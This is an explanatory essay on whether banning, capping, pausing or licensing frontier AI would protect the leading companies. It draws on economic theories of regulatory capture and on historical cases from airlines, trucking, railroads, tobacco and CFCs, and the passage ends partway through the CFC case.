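# Would banning or capping advanced AI protect the companies already in the lead?

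## What does the objection say, and which proposals is it aimed at?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Some researchers, campaigners and politicians want the law to stop these models from improving past a certain point. They fear that humans would lose control of a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. By September 2026, legislators in the United States and the United Kingdom had drawn up bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, 2026). One objection to such laws is that they would leave the leading companies safer from their rivals than they are now.

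At its strongest, the objection runs like this:

1. A few incumbents, meaning companies already among the leaders of a market, have the best models and the customers, data centres and staff that go with them.
2. A challenger (a start-up, say, or a developer of open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) unseats an incumbent mainly by building something better.
3. A ban, cap or pause forbids everyone to build beyond some line, and the line sits at or just above what the incumbents already have.
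4. The same rule lets the incumbents keep and sell what they have already built.
5. Therefore the rule removes the main way in which a leader loses its lead, and it entrenches the incumbents whether or not anyone intended that.

The objection can hold even if nobody acts in bad faith, but it depends heavily on where the limit is set. If the limit is far above today's models, challengers have plenty of room to catch up, and if it is below them, the incumbents lose products they already sell.

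That is a claim about effect. Critics often add a claim about motive, that the leading companies spread fear of AI to obtain rules that protect them. Either can be true without the other. A sincere campaigner may write a law that happens to protect Google, and a cynical executive may lobby for one that ends up helping Google's rivals. To judge the effect, one has to read the proposed rules, study how AI companies compete and look at what similar rules did elsewhere, whereas the evidence on motive is what the companies lobbied for and against. In *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026), the technology adviser Eric Miller plainly distrusts Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but most of his case does not depend on Amodei's motives. He argues that only rich companies can afford independent testing and that a ten-person start-up cannot staff a complicated compliance programme.

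Motive is indirect evidence of effect, because companies know their own business. Hard lobbying for a rule by the leading companies is some reason to expect it to help them, and their opposition is some reason to expect it to hurt them.

Investors call whatever keeps competitors away from a company its "moat", an idea that Fortune (2023) credits to Warren Buffett. A regulatory moat is a rule that keeps challengers away because they find it harder to satisfy than established companies do. Regulatory capture occurs when a rule or regulator is bent to serve the industry it governs instead of the public. Miller gives the example of a drug industry that designs the approval process for generic drugs and makes it so costly that no generics reach the market. A regulatory moat is defined by a rule's effect, whatever its origin, so it can exist without capture, as when honest legislators misjudge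 the costs to small firms.

### Five kinds of rule

A ban forbids everyone from doing something. In the US Congress, Sanders and Casar have proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would bar any person or entity from developing or deploying superintelligent AI. Individuals who violated it would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty."

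A cap limits how much computation may be used to train a model, or what the model may be able to do. An example would be a law against any training run above 10^26 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of computing).

A pause halts development beyond the present level, either for a set time or until certain conditions are met. The Sanders-Casar bill also includes a pause, which would stop advanced development until a new federal agency was running and had clear rules and a process for reviewing models.

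Pacing slows the improvement of the most capable models without halting it. In 2026, Amodei asked the frontier laboratories to coordinate their speed. Tursor promptly accused the leaders, in the blog post *Freeze the Board* (2026), of wanting to stop the competition while they were ahead. Tursor argued that they wanted this because small specialised models, and training spread over scattered hardware, had begun to threaten them. That explanation fits poorly with pacing, because a rule that slowed only the most capable models would leave those rivals free to carry on.

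Licensing makes an activity illegal unless an authority approves it. In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for a licensing agency.

The differences matter because the standard argument that regulation protects incumbents is about licensing. To get a licence, a company needs lawyers, auditors, test facilities and people who know the regulator. These cost a company of ten employees nearly as much as a company of ten thousand, so they burden the smaller company more. The argument is much weaker against a flat ban, because OpenAI's lawyers cannot win it permission to build superintelligence if nobody can have permission. A critic of a ban has to show instead that stopping every company at the same limit would keep the current leaders ahead.

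Real proposals mix bans and caps with approval requirements, though. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill ends in a review process, and every developer who wanted to resume would presumably have to bear the cost of getting through it. A compute threshold can also be used in either kind of rule. Under a cap, nobody may exceed it, but under the scheme that Altman sketched for the Senate, a developer could exceed it with a licence, which a well-funded company could get.

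### How the charge entered the debate in 2023

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated a document inside the company arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a moat and that open-source developers were overtaking both. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked in March, and within weeks outsiders were adapting it to new uses for about $100 each time. Sernau wrote that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion parameters that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion parameters. He wanted Google to work with these developers and to publish some small models of its own.

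The memo does not discuss government regulation. It was one employee's opinion, and Patel and Ahmad, who published it, disagreed with it. But it gave later critics a reason for suspicion, because a company that can't keep competitors out with its technology might well want regulation to do so.

Altman testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee twelve days after the leak. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a record of the hearing, he proposed a new agency that would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. He also wanted safety standards and independent audits. He thought a threshold based on the amount of computation would be easiest, but he preferred one based on what a model could do, such as helping to create new biological agents. He said the pressure should fall mostly on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and that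 the law should leave room for start-ups, open-source projects and independent researchers.

The worry about capture came up at the same hearing. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman and also favoured licensing, warned of rules so heavy that "only the big players can do it". Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, made a similar point. Earlier, Senator Cory Booker had asked about corporate concentration, and Altman had replied that only a small number of providers would be able to make the most advanced models. He saw danger in that but also benefits, because fewer companies are easier to monitor, and he added that consumers needed enough of them to have a choice. His mention of benefits could still feed suspicion, since he headed one of the leading companies.

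Three weeks later, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave the charge its best-known form in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), borrowing the terms "Baptists" and "bootleggers" from economists. When the United States prohibited alcohol in the 1920s, the Baptists sincerely wanted drink gone, and the bootleggers made fortunes selling it illegally. In Andreessen's account, the Baptists of AI are the people who truly fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money in a cartel of government-approved vendors, protected from start-ups and open source. Andreessen argues that the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. As evidence, he says that the banks considered "too big to fail" in 2008 have grown much larger since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the American banking reform that followed the financial crisis. The banks did grow, but this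 doesn't show that the Act caused their growth.

Andreessen's bootlegger analogy also fits less well than it seems, because bootleggers got rich by breaking a ban, whereas the executives in his story would get rich by holding a licence. Under a ban on superintelligence, the closest equivalent to a bootlegger would be a secret laboratory.

Andreessen repeated the charge on a podcast, saying that big companies "basically want a government-protected cartel". Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'* that a spokesperson for Andreessen's firm declined to give examples of the companies he meant, and noted that Andreessen sat on Meta's board. Sernau had named Meta as the one clear winner from the spread of open models, so the same argument about motive can be made against Andreessen, who popularized it.

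Two prominent scientists made the same accusation later that year. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, said that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source, so they were "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) shows that he was objecting to licensing, which he thought would crush innovation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry" in a post that Tangermann quotes in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*.

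Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who fears extinction from AI, answered Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. That is a good reply to the claim about motive, at least as a claim about everyone who raises the alarm, but it doesn't address the claim about effect. Elon Musk came closer to addressing effect when he wrote that the risk lay in computer clusters costing billions of dollars, "not some startup in a garage".

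### Who makes the objection

The most familiar version of the objection comes from investors and free-market advocates. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee, Chilson (2025) bases it on the economist George Stigler's 1971 argument that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit and use it to exclude competitors. In Chilson's account, the cost of compliance is again what keeps competitors out. He also counts open models among the main sources of competition in AI, because they give small firms access to technology those firms could never afford to develop.

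Supporters of open source share that last point and care about it more. For LeCun, the worst outcome is a future in which a few American and Chinese companies control AI. The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future* reports that he objects to regulating research and development but accepts regulating products. Some leading companies also support open models. In July 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI behind a letter supporting them, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). LeCun had accused the leaders of two of those four companies of trying to shape the rules in their own favor.

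Critics of corporate power use "capture" for a somewhat different fear, that the companies praise regulation in general and then weaken the particular rules that would bind them. The AI Now Institute, a research group in that camp, points out that Altman called regulation essential in 2023 and was lobbying against a minor safety provision fifteen months later. Andreessen's remedy of fewer rules would make this problem worse.

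By the summer of 2026, the three executives LeCun had named were all publishing plans for oversight. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, Hassabis wanted a standards body that the industry would fund and the government would oversee, and Altman wanted an international forum that would certify companies and countries. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported the fear that such rules would entrench the biggest companies, which already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through certification. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had been making that charge since 2025. All three plans come close to licensing, and the argument from compliance costs is strongest against licensing.

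Opponents of an outright ban have often led with objections other than that it would protect the leading companies. ITIF, a technology-policy think tank in Washington, argued in December 2025 that prohibition would halt scientific progress and weaken the economy and national security, and it recommended incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems instead. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opposed the bill on the day its sponsors announced it because he thought a permanent and unilateral ban went too far. He still wants an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause may be necessary. The libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would outlaw. If that is right, the bill would take the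 leading companies' current products off the market along with everyone else's, and it is hard to see how that would protect their lead.

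## How can a restriction make the firms it restricts stronger?

A rule that hurts an incumbent a little and its challengers a lot can leave the incumbent richer, because a company's profit depends partly on what its rivals can do. Companies still usually resist restrictions, and usually with good reason. Economists have described several ways a restriction can help an incumbent, but each has its own conditions, and some hardly apply to a flat ban.

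### Control over who may enter

Around 1970, American oil refiners benefited from import quotas that cost consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to the refiners. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler asked why an industry with so much political power didn't take the cash instead. His answer was that a subsidy would attract new refineries, and each would take a share of the money, leaving less for the refiners who had lobbied for it.

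An industry does better if the state keeps new rivals out. Industries also want subsidies, enforced prices and measures against substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), but control over entry matters most for AI. A licensing authority can grant very few licences. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since 1938.

A rule can also hold rivals back without requiring a licence. When trucks began to take freight from the railroads around 1930, the railroads fought back partly through state limits on the weight of trucks. Texas and Louisiana allowed only 7,000 pounds of cargo on a truck that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with trains, but 14,000 pounds on a truck that served only one. The limits suited the railroads because they didn't apply to trains. A cap on AI would protect incumbents in the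 same way if it forbade something that challengers needed and incumbents could do without.

Stigler also tried to explain which industries get the regulation they want. An industry has to offer a political party votes and money, and it succeeds most easily when the people who lose are numerous and each lose little. He conjectured that concentrated industries can put more into a campaign. A small group with a lot at stake can resist. For example, farmers were the main customers of veterinarians, and states with more livestock relative to their rural population licensed veterinarians later than other states did.

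The AI industry meets some of these conditions. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), capture is more likely when innovation is rapid, resources are concentrated and the regulator knows less than the industry, all of which are true of AI. But a cap on training would take business from chip makers and data-centre builders, which are few, rich and well organised. By Stigler's reasoning, they should be strong opponents of such a law.

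Even when an industry obtains a rule, its largest firms may not benefit the most. Small firms have votes and allies in the legislature, so they have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%.

Stigler's evidence only partly supports his claim that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". Truck weight limits across 48 states followed the interests of farmers and railroads, roughly as he predicted. But in his test of occupational licensing, more than half of the estimated effects were statistically insignificant, and he conceded that the results were not robust. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that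 the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though it has become the standard reference for the idea.

The technology industry may not fit the pattern either. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator partly because of the risk of capture, yet it observes that large technology companies have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new ones.

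The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version of the theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he thinks a rule may do good on balance and still weaken competition, because large established companies can bear its costs more easily. This version is more useful for judging a ban that campaigners wrote without the industry's help.

### Costs that weigh more on rivals

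Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, worked out when a company gains from a measure that raises its competitors' costs. Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small ones. The dominant firm sets the price, and each small firm keeps producing until one more unit would cost more to make than it would sell for. If a rule raises the small firms' cost of making every unit, they produce less. Some of their customers then turn to the dominant firm, which can raise its price, sell more, or both.

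The rule may raise the dominant firm's costs as well. It still gains if, at its old level of output, the price it can charge goes up by more than its average cost. For small changes, and if the rule doesn't affect demand, that happens when:

(rise in rivals' marginal cost) ÷ (rise in dominant firm's average cost) > 1 + e ÷ [(1 − s) × f]

Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, and s is the dominant firm's market share. When the price rises by 1%, e is the percentage by which total sales fall, and f is the percentage by which the small firms expand. With invented values of 60% for s, 0.5 for e and 2 for f, the right-hand side is about 1.6. This means that for each dollar the rule adds to the dominant firm's average cost, it has to add more than about $1.60 to its rivals' marginal cost. If customers are more willing to do without the product, so that e is 2, the figure rises to $3.50.

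A company that cuts prices to ruin its rivals has to lose money first and hope to recover it later. Raising rivals' costs brings a profit at once, even if the rivals stay in business. Salop and Scheffman give the example of a mandatory product standard, which might shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

In 1987 Krattenmaker and Salop's *Exclusion and Antitrust* turned the idea into a test for courts. A court should ask whether a company's conduct has significantly raised its rivals' costs and, if so, whether this gives the company power over prices. The second question matters because if enough competitors escape the extra cost, prices stay where they were and the incumbent gains little. For instance, a customer who already runs a downloaded open-weight model has less reason to pay more for an incumbent's model.

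Firms with power over prices can keep them from falling as well as raise them. Chilson told Congress in 2025 that AI developers kept cutting the price of access to their models, often when a competitor launched a new one. A rule that ended those launches could help incumbents keep prices up without a visible increase.

Licensing raises rivals' costs most directly. A flat ban raises challengers' costs more than incumbents' only if companies have to prove they are obeying it, or if challengers need the banned activity more.

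### A compliance bill of $20 million

The lawyers, auditors and test facilities that a licence requires are mostly fixed costs. They don't raise the cost of serving one more customer, so the formula above doesn't cover them. Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that higher fixed costs can benefit a company even if it pays as much as its rivals or more, provided the costs drive a rival out or keep one from entering.

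Suppose two identical companies each earn $400 million a year, and either would earn $900 million if it had the market to itself. (A standard textbook model of two competing producers gives this ratio of four to nine.) A new rule costs each company $400 million, which wipes out both profits. If one leaves the market, the other earns $500 million after paying for compliance, $100 million more than before the rule. But if the rule cost each company only $100 million, neither would leave and both would earn less. So a restriction strengthens an incumbent in this way only if it costs enough to change who competes and the incumbent is sure to outlast its rival.

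Whether a bill is that large depends on the size of the company. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year:

- A company with $65 billion in revenue pays about 0.03% of it.
- A company with $500 million pays 4%.
- A company with $40 million pays 50%, which would probably finish it.

Measuring the cost against revenue can exaggerate the difference, though. A young company that hopes to train a frontier model pays its costs mostly with investors' money. If it has raised $2 billion, the rule costs it 1% of that each year, however little it sells. The 50% figure better describes a small firm that the rule covers even though it has no plans to train a frontier model, such as one that adapts someone else's model for hospitals.

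Legislators could spare small firms by exempting every company with revenue below $500 million. The company with $40 million in revenue would then pay nothing, and the incumbent would still pay its 0.03%. But a company would owe the full $20 million as soon as its revenue reached $500 million. If it makes 10 cents of profit on each dollar of revenue before this expense, its profit would drop from about $50 million to $30 million, and wouldn't return to $50 million until its revenue reached $700 million.

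Some owners would keep their company just below the exemption threshold, or sell it to an incumbent that already has a compliance department. The exemption would therefore help the firms that threaten the incumbents least, while a company becoming a serious challenger would face the full cost. This matters less for fast-growing companies. One that doubles its revenue every year would go from $500 million to $700 million in about six months and might hardly notice the added cost.

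A gradual rule removes the step. If the duties began at $500 million and reached their full cost only at $1 billion, each extra $100 million in revenue would bring $10 million in profit and $4 million in compliance costs, so a company would always gain by growing. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes scaling the requirements to a model's capability instead of the company's revenue. It also suggests supervised trial schemes for start-ups, free compliance software, and grants for academic and non-profit developers.

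### Limits that work like a cartel

Compliance costs help an incumbent at the expense of its rivals, but a limit on output can help every company in an industry at once. Companies that compete hard produce so much that prices fall close to costs. They would all earn more if they all produced less, but antitrust law forbids them to agree to do that, each would be tempted to cheat, and high prices would attract newcomers. A government limit can hold output down without such an agreement because the law enforces it, and if it also keeps newcomers out, prices stay high.

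Suppose an industry sells 100 units at $10 each, and each unit costs $9 to make, for a profit of $100. A pollution rule then limits production to 80 units, and the price rises to $13. The industry's profit rises to $320, and its customers pay more in total for fewer units.

Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, made the best-known case that regulation can raise profits in this way. They recognized that the gains may be uneven. According to Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, Maloney and McCormick argued that prices can rise faster than costs for the companies that comply most cheaply, even if newcomers enter. Maloney and McCormick also found unusually high share returns at fourteen textile companies around the time federal limits on cotton dust took effect. But a larger study by Hughes,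 Magat and Ricks, *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, concluded that investors expected the limits to hurt the industry or leave it unaffected, and found no advantage for the bigger cotton firms. The theory may still be right, but the cotton dust limits support it only weakly.

The theory also holds only if customers keep buying at the higher price, entry is difficult, and existing companies receive the right to produce without paying its full value. Salop and Scheffman add that even a rule that raises everyone's costs equally can increase an industry's profits, but only if barriers keep newcomers out, demand responds little to price, and the cost of an extra unit rises by more than the average cost. A flat limit or a fixed number of permits can meet these conditions, but a complete ban can't, at least for the banned product, because it leaves nothing to sell.

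The comparison with AI is loose because a cap on training limits how good the next model may be, but not how much a company may sell of its existing models, so supply doesn't have to shrink. The cap might instead reduce spending. If incumbents train new models mainly to keep up with each other, a common limit would let them all save that money without fear that one of them would train a better model anyway.

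A cap could also hurt the incumbents. Companies that can't make better products than their rivals tend to compete on price, and several developers at the same ceiling would be selling very similar models. The incumbents could then earn lower profits than they did during the race, even with the money they save by no longer racing. The result would depend on how many companies reached the ceiling and whether the incumbents had other advantages, such as customers who find it hard to switch.

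### Bootleggers and the products already on sale

Andreessen set his story of Baptists and bootleggers in the 1920s, but Yandle, the economist who coined the phrase, used it in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) for a smaller ban, the laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Bootleggers like these laws because their legal competitors have to shut for the day. As a government economist in the 1970s, Yandle had been surprised to meet companies that worried he might succeed in abolishing costly rules.

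The theory explains how a law gets passed and why it lasts. The moral campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to vote for it, and the people who profit from it, the "bootleggers", supply money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle added that the campaigners also help police the rule, so the bootleggers don't have to.

He wrote that bootleggers "want to limit competition, not intake", so they would not support a law against drinking on Sundays. A restriction helps them only if demand continues and they can meet it. After a ban on superintelligence, people would still want the best AI they could get. Incumbents might profit legally by selling older models to customers who would otherwise have moved to a challenger's better one.

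Yandle suggests looking for signs of such an alliance in the details of a rule, like grandfather clauses and standards that are stricter for new plants than for old ones. Sometimes a simple limit on output is enough. His example is the protection of the northern spotted owl in the early 1990s. The timber company Weyerhaeuser had to restrict logging on 320,000 acres, but loggers lost access to more than five million acres of federal forest. Lumber prices rose sharply, and Weyerhaeuser's quarterly profit was up 81% in a year.

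Grandfathering deserves the closest look in AI because a law against new models may leave the old ones on sale. In a simple example, two companies sell models rated on an agreed capability score. Leader's model scores 100 and takes in $40 billion a year, while Challenger's scores 70 and takes in $2 billion. Challenger has almost finished a model that scores 110 and would win $10 billion of Leader's sales. Leader has no new model to compete with it. These figures, and the revenues below, are invented to show the direction of the effect.

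| Rule | Leader's yearly revenue | Challenger's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No new law | $30 billion | $12 billion |
| No new models above 90, but existing ones may stay on sale | $37 billion | $5 billion |
| No models above 90, old or new | $15 billion | $10 billion |

With grandfathering, Challenger has to stop at 90, while Leader keeps selling a model that nobody else may match. Leader loses $3 billion of sales instead of $10 billion, so the law is worth $7 billion a year to Leader and costs Challenger the same amount.

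The result changes if the law also applies to existing models. Leader has to withdraw its main product and fall back on an earlier model that scores 85. Customers spend less because the best AI they can buy is worse than before. Challenger can now offer the better model. Compared with having no law, Leader loses half of its revenue and Challenger loses a sixth.

Even with grandfathering, Leader gains only because Challenger was about to overtake it. If Leader had a model at 120 nearly ready, and would have kept its $40 billion with it, the same law would cost Leader $3 billion a year. The level of the limit also matters, since a limit of 100 would let Challenger match Leader but never pass it. Legislators would also have to decide whether an "existing" model must be on sale or only trained, because the second definition would favor any incumbent with a stronger unreleased model.

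A flat ban can grandfather existing products by exempting them, and a licensing authority can do so by approving them automatically while making new products wait.

### How the mechanisms match the five kinds of rule

The table rates how much each mechanism would favor incumbents if everyone obeyed the rule. The ratings are judgments based on the conditions above.

| Mechanism | Flat ban | Cap | Pause | Pacing | Licensing |
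|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of entry | Weak: incumbents can't enter the banned field either | Weak, unless only challengers need to cross the ceiling | Weak, unless restarting requires approval | Weak: developers behind the frontier may carry on | Strong: an authority decides who enters |
| Raising rivals' costs | Weak, unless every developer must prove that it is obeying | Weak to moderate, depending on who must measure and report training | Weak at first, strong if a costly review follows | Weak if the duties apply only to the most capable models | Strong, unless duties grow with size or capability |
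| Bootleggers and Baptists | Possible if incumbents can still sell older models | Possible for the same reason | Possible, but only until the pause ends | Possible: incumbents can keep selling and improving | Strong: licence holders share the market |
| Cartel effect of output limits | None for the banned product, though companies may save on research | Uncertain: lower training costs, but perhaps fiercer price competition | Uncertain for the same reasons, and temporary | Moderate: a shared slower pace makes the race cheaper | Weak, unless the authority limits the number of licences |
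| Grandfathering | Strong if the ban covers models like today's best but spares those on sale; none if the line is far above them | Strong if the ceiling is below the incumbents' existing models | Strong if each company must stop at its own level; weaker if all may reach the leader's | Weak: challengers may catch up | Strong if existing products get automatic approval |

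## What happened to incumbents when other industries were banned, capped or licensed?

Evidence from other industries best supports the objection that restrictions protect incumbents where an official decided who could compete, and supports it least where a law banned an activity before anyone sold it. Most cases fall between these two, and in several of them the incumbents gained less than the objection implies.

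### Airlines, railroads and trucks under licence

When Congress set up the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938, sixteen airlines kept the right to fly the routes they already served. The bar on new national ("trunk") airlines, which Stigler had noted, lasted forty years, although traffic grew by about 15% a year. The Board also shielded the sixteen from each other. A trunk airline that wanted to join a route had to show that it would not harm the airline already flying it (Borenstein and Rose, 2014, *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?*). In 1958, on each of 23 of the 100 largest routes, a single carrier had at least 90% of the traffic, and on another 57, two carriers together had at least 90%. The Board licensed some small regional airlines after the Second World War, mostly to feed passengers to the trunks, but in 1978 they still had less than a tenth of the traffic.

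Passengers paid much higher fares as a result. The Board had no authority over flights within a single state, so fares in California give a rough idea of what tickets would have cost without it. In the mid-1960s, Pacific Southwest Airlines charged $11.43 to fly from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The cheapest ticket from Boston to Washington, a route only 59 miles longer, cost $24.65. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that regulation raised fares by as much as 50 to 100%. According to GAO's *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a report to Congress by its auditors, travellers could have saved over a billion dollars a year between 1969 and 1974.

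The airlines did not keep the money, though. The Board set fares but had no legal power to limit the number of flights, so airlines competed for passengers by flying more often, which left their planes emptier. Airlines on the California routes filled over 71% of their seats in the early 1960s, at least 15 percentage points more than the regulated trunk airlines. By the early 1970s, the regulated airlines were flying with more than half their seats empty. Whenever the Board raised fares to help them, they added flights and their costs rose to match. Airline workers probably got some of the money through higher pay, perhaps 10 to 15% of their wages.

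The licence entrenched the incumbents by keeping newcomers from taking their place, though it did not make them especially profitable. The five of the sixteen that had disappeared by the late 1970s did so through mergers.

The licence seems to have held challengers back until Congress deregulated the airline industry in 1978. *Policies for the Deregulated Airline Industry* (Kaplan and Dayton, 1988), a Congressional Budget Office study, reports that the established trunk airlines' share of domestic traffic fell from nearly 90% to 72% by 1985, and that more than 20 new airlines began flying jets between states. But most of the newcomers soon failed or sold themselves to larger airlines, and the four largest airlines' share of traffic rose from 57.7% in 1978 to 66.0% in 1987. These four had built networks around hub airports, started frequent-flyer programmes and, in some cases, owned the computer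 systems that travel agents used for bookings, all of which made it harder for new airlines to fill their planes.

But national market shares can be misleading. The effective number of competing airlines on an average route rose slightly, from 2.4 in 1983 to 2.5 in 1987. Fares are also hard to interpret. The average inflation-adjusted price of flying a mile fell by 2.1% a year in the decade before deregulation and by 2.0% a year in the decade after it, and Borenstein and Rose warn against crediting deregulation with all of the later fall.

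Critics of regulation also cite the railroads, which are a weaker example. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 created a commission to oversee railroad rates. It limited when railroads could charge more for a short journey than for a longer one over the same line, as they did where they had no competition. The Act did not require anyone to get a licence before building a railroad, so it offers little evidence about control of entry.

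Kolko (2015), in *Railroads and Regulations, 1877-1916*, first published in 1965, argued that the railroads had wanted federal regulation because their own agreements to keep rates up kept failing. Historians used to think that farmers and other shippers had forced the Interstate Commerce Act on unwilling railroads. Harbeson (1967) compared Kolko's argument with this accepted view in a reply titled *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916: Conspiracy or Public Interest?*

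Later critics disputed Kolko's evidence. Robert Bradley and Roger Donway, writing for Econlib, checked his quotations. Kolko had presented Albert Fink, who ran the railroads' scheme for sharing traffic, as urging Congress to take a "first step". Fink was describing what Congress should do if it eventually had to act, and a page later he testified that it would be better for government not to interfere, "perhaps not at any time". Charles Francis Adams, the president of the Union Pacific, asked for a commission that could only investigate and publish, then accepted somewhat more when senators made it clear that this would not be enough. Bradley and Donway read such statements as concessions by men who feared something worse. They were challenging evidence that suited their own side, since free-market writers had praised Kolko for almost fifty years. The railroad historian Maury Klein, quoted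 on the blog MasterResource, judged that Kolko's version of the capture thesis "has been pretty thoroughly demolished".

That verdict concerns what the railroads wanted, but they could have gained from a law they disliked. Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast's *The Economic Incidence of the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* examined share prices around the Act's passage and concluded that it benefited both the railroads and the customers who shipped goods over short distances. The railroads lost some of their gain once the commission began interpreting the rule. This result doesn't fit very well with the older histories, which describe the Act as a law for farmers, or with Kolko's account of it as a law for the railroads.

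Trucking is a better example of how the same commission could help incumbents. Congress gave it power over interstate trucking in 1935, and existing truckers kept their routes while newcomers had to apply for theirs. Rose later estimated that about 15% of the revenue of regulated small-shipment carriers was above what they would have earned in a competitive market. Unlike the airlines, they did not lose all of that excess by competing with one another.

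### Cigarette makers after the advertising ban and the 1998 settlement

A ban on cigarette advertising on American radio and television took effect in January 1971. Anyone could still make and sell cigarettes, but a company with a new brand had lost the quickest way to advertise it nationwide. The established companies did little to fight the ban, and in 1969 they had offered to stop broadcast advertising voluntarily if Congress would protect them from antitrust suits for agreeing to do so. One reason was that since 1967, broadcasters that carried cigarette advertisements had also had to give time to anti-smoking messages. Most of those messages disappeared along with the advertisements. Smoking per adult, which had been falling, rose for the next two or three years.

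*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) lists three studies, by Eckard, Gallet and Clark, that found restrictions on advertising had made the cigarette market more concentrated, and a fourth that found the same for alcohol. This is the most direct evidence here that a partial ban can help existing sellers as a group. Their ranking can still change, however. R. J. Reynolds was far ahead of Philip Morris when the cigarette advertising ban began, but Philip Morris overtook it in 1983. The ban may well have helped Philip Morris, since its Marlboro brand was already famous and new brands would have been a bigger threat to it than old ones.

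The Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998 protected the incumbents more deliberately. The four largest cigarette companies settled lawsuits with 46 states by agreeing to pay the states roughly $206 billion over 25 years and accepting limits on marketing, including bans on billboards and cartoon characters. Each company's payments depended on how many cigarettes it sold, much like a tax, and the companies quickly raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack.

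Taxing only four companies would have given their competitors an advantage, so the tobacco settlement dealt with the other companies in two ways. A smaller company that signed within 90 days paid nothing on sales up to its 1998 market share, or up to 125% of its 1997 share if that was higher. It paid like everyone else on sales above that level, which gave existing small companies a reason to sign but discouraged them from growing. State laws encouraged by the settlement required companies that didn't sign to put money into escrow for every cigarette they sold. A state that failed to pass or enforce such a law risked losing part of its own settlement payments, which gave the states a financial interest in the incumbents' sales.

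Cheap rivals gained market share anyway. The first escrow laws let a company that sold in only a few states reclaim most of the money it had paid into escrow. Companies outside the settlement had well under 1% of the market in 1997 and roughly 8% in 2003, when states began to close this loophole. The settlement shows how far incumbents will go to protect themselves when they help write the rule, and how easily they can get the details wrong.

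### DuPont and the phase-out of CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once cooled most refrigerators and propelled most aerosol sprays. In the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Two chemists proposed in 1974 that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, and over the next fifteen years DuPont faced two rounds of restriction that affected it very differently.

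The first round of CFC cuts hurt DuPont. In 1975 Johnson Wax and other consumer companies announced that they would stop using CFCs in sprays, and the federal government then banned most of the remaining aerosol uses. Pielke notes in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that Congress began with uses that had readily available substitutes. DuPont did not own those substitutes, and a spokesman complained that the timetable left the company with no short-term replacement for aerosol products. European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, according to Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) in *There's Money in the Air*. The Americans now had more factories than they needed, and CFC prices barely kept up with inflation for more than a decade.

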